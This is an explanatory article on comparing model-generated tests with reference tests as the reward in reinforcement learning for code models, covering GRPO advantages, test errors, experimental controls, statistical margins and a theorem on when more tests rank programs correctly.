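# Generated tests versus ground-truth tests as the reward in code reinforcement learning

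## How a code model is trained with tests as the reward

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. Developers often improve one with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, an automatic procedure gives each attempt a score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring procedure is usually a set of tests, each of which runs the program on some input and checks the output.

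People wrote many of the tests now used as rewards, and others came from running a trusted solution and recording its outputs. A language model can also write tests, usually at much lower cost. Training the same model on both kinds of test and comparing the results directly measures how much correctness is lost by using the cheaper tests. In such a comparison, the *policy* is the code-writing model being trained. *Reference tests* are the tests that the experiment treats as ground truth, whoever wrote them. *Generated tests* are tests that a model, called the *test writer*, wrote for use as the reward. The test writer may be the policy itself, given a different prompt.

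### One training step

Take an exercise from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. The program receives two lists and must return the elements they have in common, sorted and without repeats. Suppose the policy writes four programs:

- Program A is correct.
- Program B sorts the common elements and then converts the list to a set, which does not preserve order. ChatGPT really made this mistake, as Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, showed.
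- Program C walks through the first list and keeps whatever also occurs in the second. It neither sorts nor removes repeats.
- Program D returns the sorted elements of either list, where the problem asked for those in both.

The training system runs every program on every test and records 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

| Test | Input lists | Expected output | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
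| 1 | [4,3,2,8] and [] | [] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | [5,3,2,8] and [3,2] | [2,3] | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | [4,3,2,8] and [3,2,4] | [2,3,4] | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | [6,8,1] and [6,8,1] | [1,6,8] | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | [1,1,2] and [1,1] | [1,1] | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a table the passing matrix, but puts the programs in the rows. The inputs of tests 1 to 3 come from HumanEval. Liu and colleagues added the input of test 4 in their larger version of the benchmark. Test 5 is an invented example of a test writer's mistake, in which the expected output keeps a repeat that the problem says to remove.

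Start with tests 1 to 3 only, and give a program reward 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise. A and B get 1, C and D get 0. The algorithm now has to turn these rewards into a direction for the update. Most of the experiments on this subject use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close relative. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model, introduced it. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. Each program's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

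Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

With rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B have an advantage of +1 and C and D have −1. The update raises the probability of every token (word fragment) in programs A and B and lowers it for C and D. A clipping rule usually limits how far a single update can go, and some set-ups add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy then writes programs for new problems, and the cycle repeats, typically for hundreds of steps. Groups are larger in practice. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per question, and 8 or 16 is common for code.

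When test 4 is added, only A passes everything. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, and the advantages become +1.73 for A and −0.58 for each of the others. A program is reinforced more strongly when it is the only one to pass. If test 5 is added too, no program passes everything. All four rewards are 0, which is also the group's average, so the policy learns nothing about this problem from that step. The same happens when every program passes. Fan and colleagues therefore discard problems whose passing matrix has too little variety before training begins.

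### Wrong programs that pass and correct programs that fail

The example contains both of the errors that matter later. Program B is wrong but gets the full reward with tests 1 to 3, which is a *false acceptance*. B passes these tests because the standard Python interpreter happens to list small sets such as {2, 3, 4} in ascending order, but it lists {1, 6, 8} as 8, 1, 6. A and B get the same reward, so GRPO reinforces the bug as strongly as the correct solution.

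Test 5 produces a *false rejection* because program A is correct but fails it. If test 5 were the only test, the only rewarded program would be C, which is wrong, and the update would push the policy away from A.

Adding tests can only reduce false acceptances, but each added test could also reject a correct program. The number of wrong programs a suite catches is therefore a poor measure of its quality by itself. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*: a test with an arbitrary expected output can reject every program, including all the faulty ones. They score a suite by both the share of accepted programs that pass it and the share of faulty programs that fail it.

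### Rewarding every test or a fraction of them

The reward used so far is the all-tests reward, also called binary. An alternative is the fraction reward, or pass rate. With all five tests in the table, programs A to D earn 4/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5. This ranks the programs sensibly and gives A the largest advantage (+1.34), even though one of the tests is wrong. The all-tests reward gave no signal in this case.

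Unreliable tests give some reason to reward the fraction of tests a program passes, instead of rewarding it only for passing them all. If each expected output were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 35% of ten-test suites would be free of errors, and a correct program would fail at least one test in each of the others. But Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models with each reward, holding everything else fixed, and found no reliable gain from using the fraction. In three of four pairings of model and algorithm, the final single-attempt scores differed by at most 0.3 points. In the fourth, the all-tests reward scored higher, 46.4% to 44.2%.

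Li and colleagues argue that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being right. In one of their problems, the program must compute, for every cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells modulo 12345. A program that multiplied the whole grid into one enormous integer and then divided by each cell passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. A program with a better approach and a small bug scored lower, so training favoured the worse approach. Li and colleagues had another model sort the failed programs into near misses and wrong approaches. In 116 of the 318 problems with both kinds of failure, the highest-scoring failed program used a wrong approach. They had reason to trust their tests, so the result does not settle which reward rule is better when many of the tests are wrong. It does mean that experiments with different reward rules are hard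 to compare, whatever the source of their tests.

### Why the expected output is the hard part

A test consists of an input and an expected output, and the output is harder to write. To write an input, a model has to respect the problem's constraints, and it can write a small program to generate many inputs. To write the expected output, it has to work out what a correct program would return without having one to run. *DuET* (2026) treats these as separate stages and describes the second as still difficult. Software engineers have long called it the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever decides if an output is right.

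Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nexus*, had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, write complete tests for seven benchmarks and traced each wrong test to its cause by hand. On six of the benchmarks, the expected output caused 80% to 91% of the errors, and on the seventh no error came from the input. Liang and colleagues measured how often the expected outputs are right. They kept only generated inputs on which all the available accepted solutions gave the same answer, and compared the model's expected output with that answer. On 114 programming-contest problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model's outputs matched 28% of the time, and the newer Qwen3.5-9B's matched 50% of the time. Only 3% and 5% of their test suites, which had at most three tests each, were entirely correct. Both models are small, and Qwen3.5-9B ran with its reasoning mode off. A stronger test writer should do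 better, but we can't estimate by how much from these figures.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* that writing a good test can be much easier than solving the problem, because a test needs the answer for only one input, while a solution needs an algorithm for all of them. This is true, and it is compatible with the error rates above, because the test writer can choose inputs whose answers it is able to work out. But easy inputs tend to make weak tests. Test 1 in the table, for example, uses an empty list, which makes the test simple to get right, and program C passes it.

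One way to get a test's expected output is to run a program. Older test generators such as EvoSuite run the code under test and record what it currently does, which, as *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out, assumes that the code is correct. This would not work as a reward, because a policy's program would always pass tests based on its own output. A trusted solution can supply the expected output instead. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran up to eight human-written solutions per problem on model-generated inputs and kept the outputs where solutions agreed. Experiments differ a good deal in how much of this trusted material the test writer can use.

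When a trusted program supplies a test's expected output, the input is the part most likely to be wrong. A correct program may return anything, or crash, on an input that the problem statement rules out. Liang and colleagues took inputs that one accepted solution had handled but on which other accepted solutions failed or disagreed. They gave a sample of 300 to two doctoral students, who judged about 94% of them invalid.

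### Why generated tests are wanted, and what "ground truth" means

Reference tests are scarce. According to He and colleagues, the human-written tests for most contest problems are proprietary, so outsiders cannot collect them. Submitting programs to the contest site for a verdict is far too slow for a training run that needs verdicts on hundreds of programs per problem. Paying experts to write tests, or to write trusted solutions from which tests can be computed, is expensive.

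Generated tests are much easier to scale. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started with 124,000 coding questions and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one and "imagine" around 20 tests for it. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, then wrote a program for each question. They deleted every test the program failed and every question with fewer than five remaining tests, which left 89,000 questions with about 16 tests each. When the program is wrong, this filter can keep an incorrect test that shares the program's mistake or delete a correct test that exposes it.

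Reference tests have these problems too, and "ground truth" only names their role in an experiment. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes the ground-truth reward, which reflects what the developer wants, from the proxy reward that training uses in its place, and it counts unit tests as proxies. This includes human-written tests. He et al. report that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a widely used training set, are wrong. Sometimes the generated test is better. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a problem for which a new generated suite failed 7% of the solutions that the dataset had labelled correct. Manual inspection showed that the test was valid and the solutions had real bugs.

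### Reward, benchmark score and correctness

These experiments involve three quantities that are easy to confuse. The *training reward* is the policy's score on the tests used to train it. The *benchmark score* is its score on other problems, using held-out tests that never serve as a reward. *True correctness* is whether a program gives the right result on every valid input. Users care about true correctness, but the comparisons don't measure it directly. A formal proof could establish it for a given program, but benchmarks rely on finite sets of tests, so their scores depend on which tests they include. When Liu and colleagues gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, the scores of the 26 models they evaluated fell by up to 19% to 29%, depending on the number of attempts allowed, and two open models that had trailed ChatGPT moved ahead of it.

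*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python problems, in two sets of runs that differed only in the source of the reward. One set used the problems' original tests, about three per problem. The other used about a hundred additional tests per problem, taken from an automatically extended version of the dataset. The experiment therefore compares a small suite with a large one, not human-written tests with model-written ones. After 400 steps, across five repetitions, the small-suite runs received 8.37 percentage points more reward but scored 0.20 points lower on held-out problems. The 90% interval for that gap in scores, −0.42 to +0.74, includes zero, so the benchmark shows no clear difference between the two suites.

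Zhang then audited all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the small suite but failed the large one. About 48% were wrong. Many of the rest failed because the large suite contained tests that rejected correct code and inputs that broke the problem's rules. The held-out scores came from tests in the same extended dataset, so the 0.20-point gap is a difference in passing those tests, including the faulty ones.

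## Designing a comparison of two test sources

A comparison of test sources consists of two or more training runs, called *arms*, that differ only in the source of the reward. One arm gets its reward from reference tests and another from generated tests. The same held-out tests then score both policies.

Many papers on generated tests don't include a run that uses reference tests as the reward. Zeng and colleagues, for example, trained models with either generated tests or a reward model learned from those tests, and compared them with the same models before this training. Using the generated tests directly raised the average of nine benchmark scores from 44.4% to 52.3% for the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 55.2% to 55.9% for the instruction-tuned version. So generated tests can improve a policy, but we can't tell from these experiments how large the gains would have been with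 reference tests.

### What the arms must have in common

Both arms should start from the same checkpoint and train on the same problems. People who generate tests usually discard some problems in the process, and Zeng and colleagues lost 28% of their questions this way. If the reference arm keeps the full set, the gap between the arms partly reflects which problems each policy saw. It is safer to run any filter, such as ZeroCoder's filter for variety in the passing matrix, only once and use the same set of problems in every arm. The filter must not use reference material if the generated-test arm has to work without it. For instance, keeping only the problems on which the generated tests agree with a trusted solution would remove most of the errors the experiment should study.

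The right number of tests per problem depends on the question. With equal numbers, the experiment measures whether a generated test is as useful as a reference test. But generated tests are easy to produce, and a developer who chose them would probably use more of them, so measuring the effect of that choice requires a separate arm with more generated tests per problem.

Both arms should also use the same reward rule, since Li and colleagues found that the fraction reward can favour different programs from the all-tests reward. Even a shared rule can affect the arms unequally, because wrong expected outputs reduce a correct program's reward more under the all-tests rule than under the fraction rule. If the generated tests contain many errors, running both arms under each rule is worthwhile.

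Two arms trained for the same number of steps can learn different amounts. GRPO learns nothing from a group of programs that all get the same reward, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes a variant that filters out such groups. With this variant, an arm whose tests reject almost every program will either learn from fewer groups per step or sample more programs to fill the batch. The experimenter should therefore record the number of programs sampled and the number of groups with mixed rewards, as well as the number of steps. If the policy writes its own tests, the total compute should include the compute used to write them.

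Tuning can favour one arm without anyone noticing. A learning rate that works well with reference tests may work badly with generated tests, so each arm should get the same tuning budget. Using reference tests to pick the best checkpoint of the generated-test arm also gives that arm information from the reference tests. *MLToolBench* (2026), a paper on agents that do machine-learning work, avoids this by scoring the final checkpoint of every run.

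### How much reference material the generated tests used

Generated tests fall into three classes, according to their access to reference material:

- *Reference-checked tests* have expected outputs that someone computed, corrected or filtered with a trusted solution.
- A *reference-trained test writer* learned from trusted tests or solutions, and may then write tests for new problems without them.
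- *Label-free tests* involve no trusted tests or solutions at any stage of the experiment's own training. (The test writer's original training will have included a great deal of human code, which nobody can undo.)

In an abstract, "without ground truth" may mean that no human wrote the tests, although a human-written solution supplied every expected output. It may also mean that the test generator was not given a solution when it wrote the tests, although it had learned from solutions earlier. Or it may mean that only one kind of reference material was missing. For example, CURE, the method from *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trains without ground-truth programs but with ground-truth tests.

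Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) avoid this confusion in the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* by recording access separately for training, generation and final evaluation. For example, PyTester writes tests from only a function's description and signature, but its training reward came from running a reference program, so they warn against calling it simply "code-free". They also record access for each experimental variant rather than for each paper, since one paper may contain several.

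Reference material can also enter through the problem statement. If a model describes a function by reading a buggy implementation, a test writer that sees only the description may still reproduce the bug. AceCoder has a mild form of this problem. It gave GPT-4o-mini an existing program along with each question to rewrite, so some of the program's behaviour may survive in the rewritten question. The tests are still close to label-free, because no one had verified the programs and AceCoder left them out of its dataset.

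These questions usually settle where an experiment belongs:

1. Did trusted tests or solutions contribute to the data or the reward that trained the test writer?
2. What program produced or checked the expected outputs, and who wrote that program?
3. What did the experimenters compare the tests with when they deleted bad tests or bad problems?
4. Where did the problem statements come from?
5. Did anyone use reference tests to choose the settings, the stopping point or the checkpoint?

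### Control arms without tests

If the two arms finish with the same score, the generated tests may have carried as much information about correctness as the reference tests, or the policy might have improved by about that much with almost any reward.

Something close to this happened in mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the reward for correct answers with increasingly useless rewards. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems, by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points, rewarding answers by coin toss raised it by 21.4, and rewarding anything in the answer box raised it by 13.8.

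These gains depended on the model and the benchmark. The two OLMo2 models in the same study improved substantially only with correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models' training data, correct answers had a clear advantage even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the other rewards changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Researchers still disagree about why a random reward helps. In a revised version, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which can amplify whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, tends to reason by writing Python that it never runs, and its answers are more often right when it does. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects the clipping explanation, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training makes the model retrieve memorised answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has memorised some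 benchmark problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which it was given 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for a Llama model. But memorised answers can't fully explain the effect, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also got large gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems.

For code, the nearest equivalent is an experiment by Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*. They trained four code models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with five different rewards, on 1,438 hard problems from AceCoder's dataset. One reward was the share of tests passed. Another was the score from Pylint, a program that reads Python code without running it and reports undefined names, unreachable code, poor style and the like. Pylint never sees the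 problem statement, so it has no way of knowing what the program should do. Averaging the five benchmark scores for each model gives these results:

| Model | Untrained | Pylint reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.1 | 70.0 | 72.6 |
| Seed-Coder | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| DiffuCoder | 53.9 | 55.5 | 52.2 |
| Dream-Coder | 58.8 | 61.4 | 59.4 |

On three of the four models, the Pylint reward did at least as well as the tests. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is a strong alternative to running tests, which seems too strong, since each figure comes from a single training run and several of the differences are tiny. The tests also came from AceCoder, so a model had written them, and the experiment has no reference arm. It does show that a set-up like this one can fail to distinguish a reward based on tests from one that does not depend on the problem. When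 trained on easy problems, Qwen2.5-Coder reached 91.5% on HumanEval with a reward for producing any extractable code, and 90.2% with the test reward. If two sources of tests had finished that close together in the same set-up, we would have learned very little about either.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, used a control with no external information, in which they rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for being confident in its own output. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, one version of this reward peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, while the arm with real tests reached 15.4% at step 100. The confidence arms then got worse, and their answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer. An experimenter who stopped at step 30 would have wrongly concluded that tests were unnecessary.

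A good comparison includes at least one arm whose reward carries no information about correctness. Gupta and Joshi recommend both a random reward and a format reward, more than one family of models, and a benchmark newer than the models. Using other model families matters because 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model.

Random-reward controls need several repetitions because their results can vary widely between runs. Mao and colleagues ran the same random-reward training eight times from one OLMo-2 checkpoint, which began at 13.5% on their arithmetic problems. Four runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four gained little or nothing. A single run could have supported either the conclusion that random rewards help or the conclusion that they don't. They also saw gains from random rewards on short Python problems at later checkpoints, but they plot the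 best of several runs for those, so the plots don't show how a typical run would perform.

### Recovered share

It is natural to ask how much of the benefit of reference tests the generated tests preserve. Let U, R and G be the held-out scores of the untrained model, the reference arm and the generated-test arm. The *recovered share* is

(G − U) / (R − U).

If reference tests raise the score from 40% to 50% and generated tests raise it to 48%, the recovered share is 80%.

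The recovered share is easy to overinterpret. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, random rewards have a recovered share of 74% (21.4 divided by 29.1), and rewarding wrong answers has one of 83%. Replacing U in the formula with the score of a control arm partly corrects for this. Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding agreement with the model's own most common answer, which gained 27.1 points. Its recovered share is 93% when measured from the untrained model but 74% when measured from the random-reward arm.

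The formula is unreliable when the reference arm gains little, because the denominator is then close to zero. If Pylint replaces the generated tests in the table above and AceCoder's tests replace the reference tests, the recovered share is −72% for Qwen2.5-Coder, 133% for Seed-Coder, −99% for DiffuCoder and 438% for Dream-Coder. Pylint improved DiffuCoder, while AceCoder's tests made it worse. None of these percentages is useful, and their average would be even less so. The gap in points, R − G, is always meaningful and should be reported first. The share is worth adding only when the reference arm's gain is several times its standard error.

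A badly measured starting score causes the opposite problem. If reference tests really add 5 points and generated tests add 2, the share is 40%. But if the untrained model also loses 10 points to formatting errors, and both arms quickly learn the format, the measured gains become 15 and 12 and the share becomes 80%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who re-examined several published claims about reinforcement learning, argue that a trained model should at least beat the same model with a better prompt, which requires no training. The score with that better prompt is also a suitable value for U. A format-reward arm will also reveal the problem, since it gains those 10 points without any tests.

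### Sampling error

Suppose the benchmark has 300 problems, including 30 that only one of the two policies solves. The other 270 don't affect the difference in scores. If the reference arm's policy solves 18 of the 30 and the generated-test arm's policy solves the other 12, the gap is 6 problems, or 2 percentage points.

To find the standard error, score each problem +1 if only the reference arm solves it, −1 if only the other arm does, and 0 otherwise. The variance of this score is the share of disagreements minus the square of the gap. The second term is tiny, so the standard error is about

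√(0.10 / 300) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side, from −1.6 to +5.6 points. The experiment is compatible with a small advantage for the generated tests and with a large loss.

This calculation pairs the two policies' results on each problem, since both attempted the same set. Treating the scores as unrelated, with both near 50%, would give a standard error of 4.1 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends the paired calculation and estimates that on HumanEval it reduces the gap two typical models need for significance from about 11 points to about 8. For two typical models at 50% on 300 problems, Wang's rule of thumb gives a paired standard error of 2.9 points, which corresponds to disagreement on a quarter of the problems. Policies that share a starting checkpoint may well disagree less, but it is better to count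 the disagreements than to assume 10%.

Sampling many programs per problem and averaging their results also makes smaller gaps detectable. Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together bring the smallest detectable gap on HumanEval down to 2 to 4 points. Averaging reduces the random variation from which programs the policy happened to write, but not the variation from which problems the benchmark contains.

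Sampling more programs per problem also cannot replace repeated training runs. A run's random seed determines details such as the order of the problems, and it affects the policy's answers to all the problems together. If an unlucky run teaches the policy a bad habit, sampling 32 programs per problem only measures the effect of that habit more precisely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, repeated the same training recipe, changing only the seed. The results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar implied.

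Three identical reinforcement learning runs in *MLToolBench* scored 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, a standard deviation of 1.0 point. *QLPO* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7 points, averaged over five benchmarks. If the standard deviation is 1 point and each arm is trained once, the difference between the arms' scores has a standard deviation of 1.4 points from training variation alone. With three runs per arm, the standard deviation of the difference between their mean scores falls to 0.8 points.

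Using the same seeds in both arms can make the comparison more precise still. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares a new training method with GRPO on mathematics, using three shared seeds. On the smaller model, the new method leads by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The standard error of the average lead would be 0.44 points if the runs were treated as unrelated, but it is only 0.10 when they are paired by seed, because the three differences are so similar. Three pairs are too few to count on the same reduction elsewhere, but sharing seeds requires no extra runs.

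### Setting a margin for parity

A gap that is not statistically significant does not establish parity, though it is often reported that way. In the example with 300 problems, the 2-point gap is not significant, and a 3-point gap would not have been either. On a smaller benchmark, even larger gaps would not be significant, so this practice makes a report of parity more likely when the experiment is less able to detect a difference.

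To claim parity, the experimenter has to show that the loss is smaller than some margin. The margin is the largest loss that would be acceptable in exchange for cheaper tests, and it has to be fixed before the results are in. One way to choose it is through the recovered share. If earlier runs suggest that reference tests will add 8 points, and the developer wants to keep at least three quarters of that, the margin is 2 points. The claim succeeds if the whole 90% interval for R − G lies below 2. (This corresponds to a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a loss as large as the margin.)

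Meeting this requirement takes a large benchmark. With 300 problems and the two arms disagreeing on 10% of them, the interval extends 3 points either way, so the claim of equivalence fails even if the arms finish with identical scores. To have an 80% chance of supporting the claim when the sources really are equal, the benchmark needs about 1,550 problems. That figure doesn't account for variation between training runs, which alone produces an interval of about 1.7 points either way with three runs per arm and a standard deviation of 1 point.

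The reference arm's actual gain also needs checking. If it is 1 point when the plan assumed 8, the untrained model is also within the 2-point margin, so parity doesn't show that the generated tests were a useful reward. The same is true if the random-reward arm is within the margin.

Zhang's comparison of small and large test suites would meet a margin of 1 point, because the entire 90% interval for the gap is below 1 point. This is a much stronger result than finding no significant difference.

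## How errors in the tests change what the model learns

An experimenter can learn much about a source of generated tests before starting a training run. The starting policy writes several programs for each of a few hundred problems that have trusted tests. The experimenter scores the programs with the generated tests, computes the advantages that GRPO would assign, and uses the trusted tests to identify the correct programs. If the correct programs get higher advantages than the wrong ones, the first updates will push the policy toward correct programs.

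### One wrong test in a group of eight

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for a problem and three are correct. Two of the five wrong programs misread the problem in the same way, and the other three have unrelated bugs. The advantages depend on which test supplies the reward:

| Test | Three correct programs | Two that share a misreading | Three other wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and demanding | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
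| Correct but easy | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Wrong expected output | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

In the last row, the tests contain the same misreading of the problem as the two programs. Only those two pass, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each of the two gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = +1.73, and the other six get −0.58. The update makes the misreading more likely and the correct programs less likely.

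If none of the programs had shared the mistake, all eight would have failed and the policy would have learned nothing from the problem. A wrong test therefore does the most harm when the policy tends to make the same mistake as the test writer, which is a concern when they are the same model.

The accuracy of generated tests has to be measured within each problem, because GRPO compares programs within each problem. Suppose the policy gets seven of eight programs right on an easy problem, and the generated test accepts all eight. On a hard problem it gets one of eight right, and the test rejects all eight. All eight programs for each problem then get the same reward, so neither problem contributes anything to the update. Pooled over both problems, though, the tests look excellent, because they accept 7 of the 8 correct programs and only 1 of the 8 wrong ones.

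### Strict rewards multiply test errors

Fan and colleagues checked tests written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct against reference solutions and found that 69.1% were correct on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, and 84.4% on LiveCodeBench. If a program must pass five such tests and their errors are independent, a correct program has about a 16% chance (0.691⁵) of passing all five on MBPP and about a 43% chance on LiveCodeBench.

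These accuracies depend heavily on how the experimenter asks for the tests. For the same model, Wang and colleagues report 41.3% on MBPP and 20.6% on LiveCodeBench. At 20.6%, a correct program would pass five independent tests about once in 2,700 attempts. Wang and colleagues asked for a new example with its input and output, while Fan and colleagues asked for assertions and kept only the LiveCodeBench problems that call for a function and that a much larger model had solved. Assertions can also repeat the worked examples in a problem statement, which would make them accurate but weak. Fan and colleagues' tests may have done this, since those for LiveCodeBench caught only 6% of deliberately altered solutions on average.

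Requiring a program to pass several tests also screens out more wrong programs, so there can be a best number of tests. If a correct program passes each test with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, their chances of passing all m independent tests differ by aᵐ − bᵐ. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.5, the difference is 45 percentage points for one test, peaks at 75 points for four, and falls to 60 points for ten. With a = 0.69 and b = 0.3, the difference is largest for one test, at 39 points, and falls to 15 points for five.

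In practice, all the programs in a group are run on the same tests, so if one test is wrong, every correct program usually fails it. The fraction rule can still rank the programs correctly, as it did in the exercise about common elements. But suppose the eight programs were run on one wrong test that matches the misreading and four correct tests so easy that the two misreading programs pass them too. Those two would score 5 out of 5 and the correct programs 4, so both rules would rank the misreading programs first.

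So the fraction reward can keep a problem useful for training despite a few bad tests, provided the good tests distinguish between the programs. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, found a similar pattern in supervised training, where a model imitates selected programs. They used DeepSeek-v3 to write problems, solutions and tests, selected 70,000 programs by various rules, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times on each selection. Accepting programs that passed 60% to 80% of their tests generally gave better results than requiring 100%.

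The benefit depended on the tests. On LBPP, a relatively hard benchmark, lowering the threshold from 100% to 70% reduced the score by half a point when the test writer had seen only the problem. It raised the score by about a point when the test writer had also seen a candidate solution and some earlier tests, and had been asked to cover what those tests missed. In another experiment, requiring two passes instead of one added 3 points, but requiring three or four made the model worse.

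Part of the damage came from losing hard problems, which disappeared fastest as the filter became stricter. In a separate comparison, a model trained on a set with more hard problems scored 6 points higher than one trained on a set with more easy problems. When Gureja and colleagues held the problems fixed, training on solutions that passed most of their tests still gave scores 3 points higher than training on solutions that failed nearly all of them. Human reviewers also found that the generated tests had rejected many correct programs. Of 100 programs that had failed the generated tests, 49 passed tests written by junior programmers.

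These thresholds don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. A supervised filter that rejects a correct program loses one training example, whereas GRPO makes the model less likely to write that program if another one in its group passes. Supervised training also has no direct equivalent of the fraction reward, because a program that passes 70% of its tests is either in the training set or out of it.

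### When more tests help

Wang and colleagues give an exact condition for generated tests to rank programs correctly, in the theorem behind CURE. Take one correct and one wrong program, run both on m generated tests, and count how many each passes. The condition uses three probabilities:

- p_u is the probability that a generated test is correct.
- p_01 is the probability that the wrong program passes a correct test.
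- p_00 is the probability that the wrong program passes a wrong test.

In the last two, the first digit refers to the program and the second to the test, with 0 for wrong and 1 for correct. The theorem assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one.

A test puts the correct program one point ahead if the test is correct and the wrong program fails it, which has probability p_u(1 − p_01). It puts the wrong program one point ahead if the test is wrong and the wrong program passes it, which has probability (1 − p_u)p_00. Otherwise the difference stays the same. The average change per test is

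μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00.

As the number of tests m grows, the difference in score divided by m approaches μ, by the law of large numbers. The probability that the correct program scores higher therefore approaches 1 if and only if μ is positive. Wang and colleagues also show that when μ is positive, this probability is at least about 1 − exp(−μ²m/8). If μ is negative, the probability approaches 0, so adding tests makes the wrong ranking more likely.

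If p_u = 0.69, p_01 = 0.42 and p_00 = 0.15, then μ is positive, at 0.69 × 0.58 − 0.31 × 0.15 = 0.35. The correct program passes more tests than the incorrect one about 85% of the time with five tests and more than 99% of the time with twenty.

μ can be negative even at the same accuracy of 0.69 if the tests are easier and the mistakes are more often shared. With p_01 = 0.7 and p_00 = 0.8, μ = 0.69 × 0.3 − 0.31 × 0.8 = −0.04. The correct program then scores higher about a quarter of the time with 100 tests and about 3% of the time with 1,000 tests.

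In the positive case, p_01 and p_00 are close to measured values. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a test writer only for tests that every correct program passed, p_01 was 42.2% and p_00 was 14.7%. A reward based on μ lowered them to 36.5% and 9.1%. With p_01 = 0.42 and p_00 = 0.15, μ is positive whenever more than about 21% of the tests are correct, so a set of tests can be mostly wrong and still rank programs correctly, as long as wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests.

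The theorem is about the number of tests passed, so it applies to the fraction reward. If the tests are independent, a positive μ still means a correct program is more likely than a wrong one to pass under the all-tests rule. But both probabilities shrink as tests are added.

### Misreadings that tests share

The proof assumes that the tests are independent draws with the same three probabilities throughout. This may be nearly true for one problem and one pair of programs, since a model can write each test without seeing the others. But the probabilities differ between problems. If a problem statement misleads the model writing the tests, most of those tests will be wrong in the same way.

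Suppose a test writer is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the problems, but misreads the rest and is right only 6% of the time on those. Its average accuracy is again 69%. On the misread problems, a program based on the same misreading might pass 90% of the wrong tests. With p_01 still at 0.42, μ would be −0.81 on those problems, even though it averages +0.18 over all the problems. Adding tests would improve the ranking on three quarters of the problems, but on the rest it would make the wrong program almost certain to score higher than the correct one.

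The exercise about common elements shows how this could happen. If the test writer mistakenly keeps repeats, its expected output will be wrong whenever a repeated element occurs in both lists. Its tests on other inputs may be correct, but they can't expose a program that makes the same mistake, so asking for fifty more tests doesn't help.

Wang and colleagues mention that generated tests may favour wrong programs when a problem is ambiguous or has binary outputs. If the only possible outputs are "yes" and "no", a program and a test that are both wrong about an input will agree, so p_00 tends to be high.

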